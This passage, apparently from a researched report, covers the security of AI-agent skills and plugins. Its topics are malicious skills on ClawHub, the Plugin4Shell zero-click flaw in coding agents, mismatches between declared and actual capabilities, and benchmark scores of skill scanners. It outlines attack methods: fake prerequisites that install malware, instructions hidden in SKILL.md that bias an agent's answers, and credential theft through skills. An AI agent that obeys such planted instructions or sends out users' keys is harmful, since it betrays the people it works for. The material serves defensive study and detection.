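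AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything at the time of the attack. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin installed months earlier could turn malicious overnight. But the attacker must already control a plugin that the victim uses, either by publishing it or by taking over its repository.

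Plugin4Shell was a demonstration, and neither Constantin nor Trent reports that criminals used it. AIR built working attacks in May and told the four companies in June. The best outside confirmation is that Anthropic and OpenAI changed their products in response. According to *2 Shell 2 Furious*, an anonymous web page that mocks security firms for giving flaws catchy names, the flaw had no number in the public catalogue that companies use to track vulnerabilities. A number would help a company find which of its machines still need the fix.

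### How the companies' interests affect the reports

All four cases came from companies that gain from public concern about skills. Koi Security announced a skill scanner in the same post as its audit and ended the post with an invitation to prospective customers. Zenity Labs found the cloned skills by running agents in isolation while preparing a conference talk on that method. AIR, which sells security products, ran both demonstrations, so two of the year's best-known cases depend on what one firm chose to test and how it described the tests.

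These interests affect some claims more than others. Koi Security and Zenity Labs published the package names and digital fingerprints of the malicious files, so a company that invented malware would be easy to catch. Zenity Labs also gave dates that others can compare with archived copies of the marketplace. Estimates of scale are harder to check, and they attract the headlines. AIR's figure of 26,000 agents is the weakest, because only AIR has the records. Zenity Labs' figure of 1.7 million installations came from a public counter and is not an estimate, but such a large number next to the word "malware" still suggests more victims than anyone has found.

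Commercial interest can also affect which cases become public. A company that sells a scanner will tend to report attacks that its scanner can find, and a firm that specialises in detecting changes made after review will look for those. An honest developer's script that carelessly reads too many files attracts less publicity. Such overreach may be common, but it rarely appears in the incident reports.

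### What marketplaces and agent makers changed

After the first reports of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. User reports can help only after someone notices a problem, and users have little reason to complain about a skill that works as promised while it steals passwords. Koi Security also gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills for removal. Two weeks later, Koi's count had reached 824.

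Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the Paperclip clones within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, but TechRadar notes that people who had already installed the skills have to delete them themselves. Deleting a skill doesn't secure passwords or keys that were already stolen, so Zenity Labs recommends replacing any that the program could have read, unless users are certain that it never ran.

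Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 of Codex. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published the flaw. Google decided not to fix Gemini CLI, which it was retiring, and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity. People who kept using Gemini CLI could not rely on its pins.

None of these measures stopped attackers from uploading new skills. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET's count of malicious skills grew about fivefold during the first half of 2026. The fixes to Claude Code and Codex are more durable than removals because they protect users from any plugin that fails to match its pin, but they would not have stopped AIR's test skill, whose own files never changed.

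## Static comparison of declared capabilities with package contents

A marketplace or a company can check a package before anyone uses it by comparing what the author declares with what the files could make an agent do. This requires no judgement about the author's motives, so it can find careless overreach as well as attacks. However, the comparison depends on the author's declaration, and most skills declare very little.

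### From a package to a list of mismatches

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, set out the comparison formally. The analyst first lists the capabilities that the declaration covers, then reads the instructions and scripts and lists the capabilities they would use. Both lists need the same vocabulary, because otherwise nothing connects a tool name in a header with a line of Python that opens a file. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security company Palo Alto Networks, use 29 capabilities in seven categories, including network access, files and credentials. If *D* is the set of declared capabilities and *A* is the set found in the package, then:

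missing from the declaration = *A* \ *D*

surplus in the declaration = *D* \ *A*

This *A* is narrower than the one in Li and colleagues' consent gap, which included everything the agent's session could do.

Pandey and colleagues describe a hypothetical skill that uploads reports. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to run a Python script with a shell command. The script reads a report from the user's disk, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to an outside service. An analyst would infer four capabilities: shell execution, file reading, credential access and network access.

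The example comes without a declaration, so suppose that the author has pre-approved two tools, one for reading files and one for writing them. The comparison then gives these results:

| Capability | Declared | Found in the package | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reading | Yes | Yes | Match |
| File writing | Yes | No | Surplus |
| Shell execution | No | Yes | Missing |
| Network access | No | Yes | Missing |
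| Credential access | No way to declare it | Yes | Not compared |

This declaration understates the skill's capabilities in two places and overstates them in one, but the skill may still be what a company wants. A reviewer would still have to find out how sensitive the report is, what else the token gives access to, and whether the company has approved the destination.

Extracting the capabilities accounts for most of the difficulty. A program can search code for known operations, but only a person or a language model can extract capabilities from prose. Wu and colleagues require their model to support each capability with a quotation from the package, and this rule removed 5.7% of the model's claims. Their program can trace data through several Python functions, but it searches JavaScript and shell scripts one file at a time. If one JavaScript file reads a password and another sends it,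 the program may find both actions without connecting them.

### Capability is common and threats are rare

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 listings in July and August 2026, 3,947 from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get plenty of scrutiny, and those hardly anyone uses. Their percentages therefore describe this sample and not either marketplace as a whole.

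At least one elevated capability appeared in 4,431 listings (70%). Half of all listings could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could use the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Only 338 listings (5.4%) received a threat verdict, 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious. Roughly a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which people publish openly and honest testers also use.

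Having a powerful capability is weak evidence of an attack. The researchers scored exposure separately, on a scale of zero to ten that reflects how far a skill's capabilities reach. Of the 1,621 listings in the top two bands, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A marketplace that screens only for malice would let those 1,306 through without further review, although a mistake in any of them could do a lot of damage.

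Reading 1,621 packages by hand takes a lot of work, so Pandey and colleagues suggest starting with those that have dangerous combinations of capabilities. They found 397 listings with both credential access and network access. A second, overlapping measure counted 628 that combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. These combinations show that a leak is possible, but not that one has happened. A skill that publishes software to a company's server could easily need all three.

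### Few authors declare anything

The allowed-tools field, which lists tools the agent may use without asking, is the closest thing to a declaration that a program can check. Pandey and colleagues could read the headers of 6,061 listings, and 770 of them (12.7%) listed at least one tool. The other 5,291 listed none, so the researchers had no declared tools to compare with the package contents.

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) found similar rates in a larger collection. They gathered 18,463 skills with at least 20 installations from the marketplace skills.sh and 23,199 from GitHub repositories where developers keep skills for their own projects. They then excluded skills unrelated to software engineering and counted how often skill authors used each optional field.

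| Optional field | 13,206 skills from skills.sh | 16,244 skills from projects |
|---|---|---|
| allowed-tools | 14.95% | 12.47% |
| License | 16.06% | 9.08% |
| Other metadata | 13.08% | 10.37% |
| Compatibility | 3.98% | 3.18% |

These figures show how often the fields are present, not how accurate they are. The project sample leaves out repositories with fewer than ten stars or more than 18 skills, so it probably misses some companies with large skill collections. Still, both studies found the allowed-tools field in roughly one skill in seven or eight, even though they used data from different sources and months.

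Even an accurate list of declared capabilities can become outdated. Gao and colleagues traced 2,462 skills that developers had copied from skills.sh into their projects. Three-quarters of the copies were almost identical to the originals, and 53% never changed afterwards. Of the unchanged copies, 40.2% had missed at least one update to the original. A copied skill also brings its author's pre-approvals into a project that the author has never seen.

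Developers who maintained their own skills added material about six times as often as they removed it. A tool list would become outdated if they added steps without revising it, but Gao and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

### Understated and overstated lists

Pandey and colleagues compared the 770 tool lists with the contents of their packages. The comparison covered five classes of capability that a tool list can express, including shell execution, network access and file reading.

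| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the package | 166 | 22% |
| Understated only | 300 | 39% |
| Overstated only | 147 | 19% |
| Understated in one class and overstated in another | 157 | 20% |

Altogether, 457 lists (59%) understated what the package could do and 304 (39%) overstated it.

The two errors affect confirmation prompts differently. If the report-upload skill's list omits the shell, Claude Code will still ask before running the script, unless the user's settings already allow it. The omission mainly misleads reviewers, who may think the skill does less than it does. Overstatement is less common, but it removes a safeguard. If the list includes a file-writing tool that the skill never needs, the agent can write files without asking until the user's next message, and an instruction hidden in the report could exploit that.

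The field is a list of pre-approvals, and the format doesn't require it to be complete. An author who omits the shell so that the agent has to ask before using it has made the safer choice, but the comparison counts the list as understated. The 59% figure is therefore not a rate of dishonesty, or even carelessness.

An agent with a shell can usually read files, write them and use the network, so an author who pre-approves the shell has in effect pre-approved any upload made through it. If the list of pre-approved tools doesn't also name a network tool, a class-by-class comparison would presumably still count network access as missing.

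Skill authors most often left out shell and network access, and most often listed file reading without an apparent need for it. Pandey and colleagues suggest that authors over-request actions they can name concretely and overlook more diffuse ones. Some of the apparent over-requesting could also come from scanner errors. A skill that only gives advice on reviewing code contains no command to open files, but the agent has to open files to follow the advice. If the model fails to detect this need, a sensible pre-approval will look unnecessary.

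The two marketplaces gave very different results. On ClawHub, 17.7% of listings with readable headers declared a tool, and 88% of those tool lists were understated. On skillsmp.com, 9.9% declared a tool, and 31% of the lists (about 117) were understated. The published totals imply that between 99 and 264 lists on skillsmp.com were overstated, so understatement may not be the main error there. A single publisher accounts for 266 of the 6,309 listings, so one author's template could noticeably shift these rates.

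### Why authors cannot declare credential access

The allowed-tools field lists only tool names, so it does not show whether a skill reads credentials. A skill that declares only the shell can run a script that reads a token from an environment variable, which takes one line of code.

An author could mention the token in the free-text compatibility field, but a program would have no fixed term to check against the files. Pandey and colleagues therefore excluded credentials and environment variables from the comparison. Including them would have made the declarations of every package that uses them look understated, even when the author had been careful.

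The 166 skills with matching lists may therefore still read passwords. If the report-upload skill listed tools for the shell, file reading and the network, its list would count as accurate without mentioning its token. A permission manifest like the one *SkillGuard* proposes would let skill authors declare such access.

### Why Android apps asked for too much

Studies of phone apps had found mainly the opposite error. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined 940 apps written for Android 2.2, which had 134 permissions. Each app had to list the permissions it requested, and the user accepted the list when installing the app.

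Stowaway, a tool for finding unnecessary permissions in Android apps, worked out the largest set of permissions each app could need and flagged any request beyond it. This required knowing which permission each system function needed, but Android's documentation gave this information for only 78 functions. The researchers modified Android to log its permission checks, ran automated tests and found the requirements for 1,259 functions.

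Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%). It also flagged 18 of another 40 apps, and manual review confirmed that 17 of those 18 requested permissions they didn't need. More than half of the over-privileged apps had only one unnecessary permission, which suggests that most developers were trying to get the list right. Some confused permissions with similar names or copied bad advice from message boards. Others requested permissions for work that another app did for them. For example, 81% of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission opened the phone's own camera app.

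Android enforced these permissions. An app without network permission could not open a connection, so its developer would discover the omission when the app failed. An extra permission caused no visible fault. A skill with an incomplete tool list, however, still works, and at worst the user sees another prompt. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference between apps and skills to this lack of enforcement for skills.

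Their explanation is convincing, but it also means the Android studies could hardly have found understatement, because an app couldn't use a permission it lacked. Overstatement is about as common in both settings, affecting roughly a third of the Android apps and 39% of the skills' tool lists, but skill declarations also understate what the skills use. The rates are only roughly comparable, since five broad classes can miss surpluses that 134 separate permissions would reveal. Every Android app also had to declare its permissions, while seven in eight skill authors declared nothing.

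Android apps continued to request permissions they did not use. *Beyond Google Play* (2018), which compared several app markets, found that over-privileged apps most commonly had three unused permissions. But such counts depend heavily on the analyst's map of what needs permission. *NatiDroid* (2021) reports that two earlier maps made more than 95% of apps look over-privileged, and that in about 71% of third-party apps, the maps wrongly marked at least one necessary permission as surplus. Skills are harder to analyze because the map must cover ordinary English as well as code.

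### What running the packages added

Pandey and colleagues also ran all but three of the listings. An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 loaded each skill in a sandbox without open internet access, while software recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. A different model, usually Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the recording. The researchers also learned how apparently ordinary skills behave, because they did not limit the runs to suspicious packages as Liu and colleagues had in their January survey.

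The table shows how many listings each phase flagged. A threat is a sign of malicious intent, and a risk is a dangerous exposure regardless of intent.

| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both phases | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox only | 33 | 708 |
| Either phase | 336 | 3,339 |

The two phases overlapped on only 3% of the threats and 29% of the risks that either one found. If the phases had been unrelated, they would have overlapped on about two threats and 703 risks by chance. The actual overlap is larger, but not by much for risks.

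The two phases can disagree without either being wrong, because they can detect different things. Static analysis found unvetted third-party components in 703 listings, while the sandbox phase found them in one. A dependency can be visible in a file even if the script never uses it during a test. The sandbox phase more often found effects spreading beyond the component that caused them, in 730 listings against 526. Its 33 additional threats are weak evidence, however, because it reported only three threat patterns and the researchers already knew that two of them produced false alarms.

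A single session also uses only a small part of most packages. Half of the listings could run shell commands, but the researchers recorded shell use in only 518 (8%). One group of skills included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. The skills' other files don't mention the script, so the agent never ran it.

The recordings also include actions unrelated to the skill. The researchers ran control sessions for a smaller group of listings, and the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every session. Of the skills with a tool list, 91 used at least one comparable capability in the sandbox, and 54 of those (59%) used one that they had not declared. The static comparison found the same share, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the agent may have used some of those capabilities regardless of the skill.

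### How reliable the scanner is

When Pandey and colleagues scanned 89 listings again, the scanner gave the same verdict 84% of the time. Most of the changes involved listings that were already suspect, but two benign listings were flagged on the second scan. The researchers report that benign verdicts were about 98% consistent. At that rate, a second scan of the 5,971 benign listings would flag about 120 of them, a substantial number compared with the original 338. The 84% covers only threat verdicts, not how consistently the model infers capabilities, which matters more for the comparison with tool lists.

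Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which builds and operates the scanner. They disclose this interest and acknowledge that no outside party has evaluated the system. The company keeps its prompts, scoring rules and raw scan reports private, so other researchers can't reproduce the results in full. Human review of the flagged listings was unfinished, so the study has no precision figure. Its conclusion that marketplaces should profile capabilities as well as look for malice is in Metano Labs' commercial interest.

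The finding that most skill authors declare no capabilities is the most reliable, because anyone can count empty fields and Gao and colleagues independently found similar rates. The 59% and 39% figures are less reliable because they depend on what one company's scanner inferred.

### When a difference counts as a mismatch

Other researchers have compared packages with their descriptions instead of their tool lists, and their results vary widely. Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills from ClawHub. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9.4% of 4,556 skills went beyond their descriptions.

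The two teams define the declaration differently. Wu and colleagues use the metadata, such as the header and its description, and treat the instructions in the body of SKILL.md as part of what the skill does. He and colleagues treat all of SKILL.md as the declaration and check whether the code exceeds it. If the body of the report-upload skill says that the script sends the report to an outside service but the header doesn't, Wu and colleagues would count an undeclared capability, while He and colleagues would consider it disclosed.

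Which standard to use depends on who the declaration is for. Someone browsing a marketplace may see only the short description, so the stricter standard fits that reader better. A company's reviewer who opens SKILL.md needs to know about anything the scripts do that isn't described there.

He et al. also allow descriptions to be less detailed than code. If a description says that a skill reads files and produces a summary, it needn't name the folder where the script saves the summary. They found harmless differences like this in another 24.3% of skills. Counting these as mismatches would raise their mismatch rate from 9.4% to 33.7%. Wu et al., by contrast, also count capabilities that a skill declares but never uses, which make up 46% of their 250,706 mismatches.

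The lower figure has better support. Two researchers independently read all 4,556 skills without seeing the tool's results and confirmed 428 cases. Measured against their judgements, the tool had a precision of 84.8% and a recall of 96.5%. The reviewers and the tool applied the same definition, so these scores don't show that the definition is right.

Wu and colleagues could check only samples of the scan's results. Two language models not used in the scan upheld 61.1% of its capability claims on average. Human reviewers examined 150 mismatches, reached a definite answer on 122, and supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of those. But 28.7% of all the mismatches are surplus declarations in skills that contain no code, and these were identified only by a model reading prose. The team's classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to causes other than malice, mostly poor documentation,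 but the human reviewers did not check those labels.

Reading descriptions fills the gap that the tool lists leave around credentials. In 212 of the 413 cases that He and colleagues' tool correctly detected, the code sent a credential to an outside service and the description did not cover it. In one example, a skill claims only to read files and run a fixed analysis, but its code also reads an access key and contacts an outside address. This could be theft, or the skill's author could have forgotten to mention that the analysis uses a paid online service. He and colleagues do not judge which it is.

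### Matching promises with behaviour

A skill can stay within its declared capability categories and still not do what its description says. If the description says the skill writes a JSON file but the script writes a CSV file, a comparison of capabilities finds no mismatch, because both involve file writing. *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng et al., 2026) compares specific behaviours to catch such cases.

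The tool first uses a language model to separate the package's declared capabilities from its behaviour. Text can belong to either category, because an instruction in SKILL.md to upload a file is part of what the skill does. For each statement, the model records the action's conditions, the object it affects, its result and its location in the package. Program analysis adds further records from the code.

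The tool then links related records on each side. A promise to synchronise email, for instance, might correspond to separate steps for logging in, fetching messages and saving them. For each promise, the tool looks for a connected group of steps that together fulfil it. It then checks the reverse, looking for a promise that covers what the package does.

Meng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of inconsistency. In a conflict, the declaration and the implementation describe the same operation differently, as when the report-upload skill's declaration names the company's server but its script uses another one. An unimplemented behaviour is one that is declared but that nothing in the package carries out, such as producing a delivery receipt. An undeclared behaviour is an action that the declaration doesn't cover, such as uploading the rest of the folder along with the report.

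A tool can establish a conflict from two passages, but to show that something is missing, it has to search everywhere that thing could be. SkillConsist reports an absence only after completing that search, and otherwise leaves the question open. Removing this requirement raised the number of findings from 858 to 5,792, of which 5,039 were false.

The researchers tested the tool on the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub and 133 packages from *Skill-Inject*. Two reviewers labelled every package, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers judged 319 of the 633 packages inconsistent, including 259 of the 500 ClawHub skills (52%).

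The comparison found 442 separate inconsistencies: 218 unimplemented behaviours, 183 conflicts and 41 undeclared behaviours. When the comparison covers everything a skill promises, broken promises are much more common than undeclared behaviours. Many of the broken promises are ordinary software or documentation faults, which can waste a user's time without putting data at risk.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
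|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a package is inconsistent | 86.85% | 89.03% | 87.93% |
| Finding the right inconsistency in the right place | 67.60% | 58.14% | 62.52% |

The best competing method had an F1 score of 67.5% on the first task, barely above the 67.0% that a program would have scored by flagging every package, since half of them were inconsistent. SkillConsist did much better, but its package-level score somewhat overstates its accuracy because a package counts as correctly flagged even if the tool found the wrong problem in it. On the second task, 278 of SkillConsist's 858 findings were wrong, and it found 257 of the 442 known inconsistencies.

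More searching would not have helped much with the 185 missed cases, because in 160 of them the tool had already retrieved the necessary evidence but failed to connect the declared capabilities to the package contents correctly. A marketplace could use the tool's findings to decide what a person should read first, but rejecting packages automatically would block many skills for faults they don't have.

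Consistency also doesn't guarantee safety. Of the 133 *Skill-Inject* packages, 84 were malicious, but the reviewers judged only 60 of the 133 inconsistent. Even a perfect tool would therefore have found no inconsistency in at least 24 malicious packages. The package's files alone also can't settle whether some honest skills overreach, because, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out, the same action can be legitimate for one task and excessive for another.

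## Tests of scanners on labelled packages

Most marketplace scanners not only list mismatches but also judge whether a skill is malicious or too dangerous to install. Researchers measure how often these verdicts are wrong by labelling a collection of skills and then running the scanners on it. The best scanners now catch more than nine in ten of the malicious skills in such collections. False alarms are the bigger problem, particularly on a real marketplace, where nearly every skill is harmless.

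### How scanners reach a verdict

A rule-based scanner searches a package for listed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. It is quick and gives the same result every time, but it finds only the patterns on its list. Code analysis follows data through a program, for example from the line that reads a password to the line that sends it out. VirusTotal checks whether any of dozens of antivirus engines recognises a file as malware.

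Other scanners have a language model read the package. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses an agent that compares SKILL.md with the code and then reviews its own findings. Skill-vetter is itself a skill that takes a coding agent through a checklist.

Many products combine rules with a model, and their errors depend on how they combine them. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove any that came from a rule. In Nvidia's SkillSpector, a model reviews all the findings and discards those it can't confirm. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 1,477 skills. Adding a model raised the Cisco scanner's recall from 36.1% to at least 88.1%, but also raised the share of harmless skills it flagged from 12.0% to about 17%. For SkillSpector, that share fell from 17.3% to 7.0% with one model and rose to 22.2% with another.

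Adding a weak model to a scanner may make it less accurate. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran the Cisco scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Without a model, it flagged 91% of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones. With a small model, it flagged 85% of the malicious skills and 40 of the harmless ones.

### The labels in MalSkillBench

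*MalSkillBench* contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sites and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. They generated the other 3,214 with a language model, which adapted known attacks to fit inside harmless skills. The generated skills cover 108 combinations of what the attack does, how it is inserted, and whether it is in code, instructions or both.

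The researchers checked that each generated skill was malicious by having an agent use it in an isolated container. They gave the agent a request matching the skill's advertised purpose and recorded its network connections, file access and processes. A program searched the records for signs listed in advance, such as contact with a particular server. GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether the expected behaviour had occurred. A skill passed if either check confirmed at least one expected behaviour, and the generating model rewrote those that failed, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 eventually passed.

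These labels are better supported for code than for instructions. A connection to a listed server appears in the log, but an instruction that changes what the agent writes leaves no such trace, so its label rests mainly on the model's judgement. The researchers also accepted an injected instruction if the agent noticed it and refused. In those cases the label shows only that the package contained a recognisable attack, not that the attack worked. Two reviewers separately examined 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label, although they could see the evidence from the automated checks.

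The harmless skills are among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had passed its security screening. The researchers do not report reading them. ClawHub's screening uses VirusTotal, which probably helps explain why VirusTotal flagged only four of the 4,000.

### Results for the twelve configurations

The researchers ran ten tools in twelve configurations, because they tested the Cisco and Sentry scanners both with and without a model.

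| Scanner | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 80.5 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 937 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 71.4 | 92.7 | 80.7 | 1,465 |
| SkillScan-Security | 56.6 | 84.0 | 67.6 | 2,542 |
| LLM Guard | 59.1 | 44.6 | 50.9 | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 78.5 | 35.6 | 49.0 | 384 |
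| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2 | 28.7 | 43.8 | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 67.3 | 28.7 | 40.2 | 548 |
| VirusTotal | 99.5 | 21.6 | 35.5 | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 76.2 | 18.6 | 29.9 | 229 |
| SkillScan | 70.0 | 14.5 | 24.0 | 244 |
| Skill Security Scan | 28.5 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 858 |

The three best configurations all use a model. Because nearly half the skills are malicious, flagging every skill would give an F1 of 66.4%, and eight of the twelve configurations scored lower. But with this mix of skills, F1 heavily penalizes scanners that flag few of them. VirusTotal and Snyk missed most of the attacks, although nearly all the skills they flagged were malicious.

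Sentry, the strongest scanner, caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills and 97.6% of the injected instructions. In their abstract, the researchers give 98.4% as its recall on malicious code and write that recall collapses on injected instructions, but their detailed results don't support this. The large falls were in other tools. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions. The Cisco scanner's recall fell from 96.5% on code to 83.1% on instructions with a model, and from 46.9% to 18.7% with rules alone.

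Attacks that put biased or false content into the agent's answers were especially hard to detect. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of them and the Cisco scanner with a model caught 32.1%. A skill that puts a favourite colleague's items first in every meeting summary would be one such attack. Legitimate skills also tell the agent what to put first, so a scanner has to decide whether the instruction serves the user.

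Newer tools have scored above 88.6%. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 90.5% for a compact model that can run on a company's own machines. The model flagged 5.1% of the harmless skills. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 96.4% for a tool that runs each skill as well as reading it.

*MalSkillBench* also tested eleven tools designed for related jobs, five for finding malicious software libraries and six for detecting prompt injection. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, caught 99.7% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Another detector, Attention Tracker, flagged all 4,000. Schmotz and colleagues' argument predicts this result, since every skill consists of instructions.

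Pairing a library scanner with a prompt-injection detector didn't reliably separate attacks from harmless skills. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs that caught nearly all the attacks also flagged most of the harmless skills. When both tools had to raise an alarm, some pairs produced no false alarms, but they caught at most 5% of the attacks.

### One trick in the wild sample

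The 703 skills collected from public sites are much less varied than the generated ones. Two accounts published 569 of them. In 607 (86.3%), the attack is a fake prerequisite like those in the ClawHub campaign.

On these skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, and it caught 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials. A marketplace that chose its scanner using the wild sample would be well protected against a repeat of that campaign but poorly against most other attacks.

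Many of the 703 packages are also duplicates. Yang and colleagues removed these, which left 193 different packages, and confirmed 148 of them as malicious. The 87.9% therefore partly measures how well VirusTotal recognises copies of the same packages.

Yang and colleagues also reviewed the 157 skills that the January 2026 survey had confirmed as malicious. They agreed that 95 were malicious, judged 34 benign, and found the rest either risky without malicious intent or too unclear to classify. Under their stricter definition, the survey's rate of malicious skills would fall from 0.16% to about 0.10%. In a scanner test, a tool that passed one of those 34 skills would be marked wrong under the survey's labels but right under the new ones.

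### Scores on other collections

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, measured how well static analysis works without a language model. Their tool gives each skill a score from 0 to 100, based on suspicious patterns, unusual data, the flow of information through the code, odd combinations of software libraries, and mismatches between the declared capabilities and the code. They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made mostly by adding attacks to real skills.

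The tool gave a randomly chosen malicious skill a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a tool on part of the data held back from its tuning, it had 89.4% precision, 62.2% recall and an F1 of 73.4%. With the fixed threshold the researchers used elsewhere, recall was almost the same but precision fell to 63.4%. At that threshold, the tool caught 143 of the 209 attacks hidden in code, 13 of the 37 aimed at the host system, and 10 of the 20 that relied on language or misplaced trust.

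Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 published skills and flagged 2,414 of them (1.75%). Most of the highest-scoring skills they read were legitimate security tools. The scan did not cover the accompanying scripts, so the low rate is weak evidence of how common attacks in code are.

Scanners that score well on one collection often do worse on another. Ou and colleagues ran the same scanners on three collections, and one scanner, SkillWard, had an F1 of 75.2% on *MalSkillBench*, 90.1% on a second collection and 13.1% on skills from the January survey. The screening model in *SkillScreen* (2026) missed 3% of 967 skills from *MalSkillBench* but 27% of 61 from the survey.

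In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by merging skills from several public collections and training simple classifiers on the words in each SKILL.md. When tested on held-back skills from the collections used in training, their best classifier flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. On collections left out of training, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills looked like in the training collections and treated unfamiliar ones as attacks. A marketplace could have the same problem if it uses a scanner tuned on someone else's data.

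### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues examined their scanners' mistakes by hand. The largest group of mistaken findings, 36%, concerned access to credentials or local data. Nearly half of these involved normal use of an online service. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent an access key to the calling service that had issued it. Other mistaken findings came from treating a missing permission list as a warning sign, although about seven in eight skill authors don't provide one. The model judges in *Skill-Inject* made a related mistake by rejecting unusual steps that the company had approved.

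For most of the attacks that scanners using a model missed, the scanner had found the malicious content but rated it too low or dismissed it on review. Better detection would not have helped in these cases, because the scanner needed a better way of assessing what it had already found.

The researchers therefore rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address both kinds of mistake. When skill-vetter ran on GPT-5.4, its false alarms on 150 new harmless skills from *MalSkillBench* fell from about 66 to 9, and it also missed fewer attacks. Average F1 rose in eight of nine combinations of model and collection. In the ninth, which paired a weaker model with an unfamiliar collection, the average fell from 44.5% to 40.2%.

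Model-based scanners can give different verdicts on the same skill when run again with the same settings. Yang and colleagues ran each one three times. On the skills from the January survey, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3% and SkillSpector for 57.4%. Overall scores barely changed in most of the tests, because errors in one run replaced errors in another. But a marketplace usually shows one verdict for each skill, so an author or user can't tell whether a second scan would reverse it.

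### Three scanners on one marketplace

ClawHub publishes results from several scanners for the same skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each skill as of 31 May 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and a set of static rules 6.6%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three.

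The scanners disagree partly because some flagged many more skills than others. SkillSpector flagged so many more than VirusTotal that, even if it had flagged every skill VirusTotal did, the two would have shared only 15.9% of their combined total. They actually shared 9.4%. VirusTotal and the static rules flagged similar numbers, so they could have shared most of their combined total, but they shared only 6.5%.

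The scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal is designed to find known malware, while SkillSpector warns about risky powers that a legitimate skill may need. ClawHub combines the scanners' results with other information to reach a final verdict. VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub classified as malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged only 6.8%. SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious.

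None of this shows which scanner was right. A language model wrote the final verdicts after seeing the scanners' results, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating those verdicts as ground truth. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, which makes SkillSpector, so their conclusion that marketplaces need several layers of checks suits their employers. They have released the data, so others can recount the overlaps.

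In *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two annotators labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results and then settled their disagreements. They marked a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a broader category than malice. A scanner based on a language model had flagged 61.1% of the skills they marked, VirusTotal 25.1% and static analysis 21.7%. An estimated 24.2% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also met the annotators' standard for review. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files matched a March archive exactly, so they may not hold for ClawHub as a whole.

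### What an alarm is worth

About half the skills in *MalSkillBench* are malicious. On a marketplace with the January survey's rate of 0.16%, there would be 160 malicious skills in every 100,000. Suppose that a scanner has a recall of 90% and flags 5% of harmless skills:

true alarms = 160 × 0.90 = 144

false alarms = 99,840 × 0.05 = 4,992

precision = 144 / (144 + 4,992) = 2.8%

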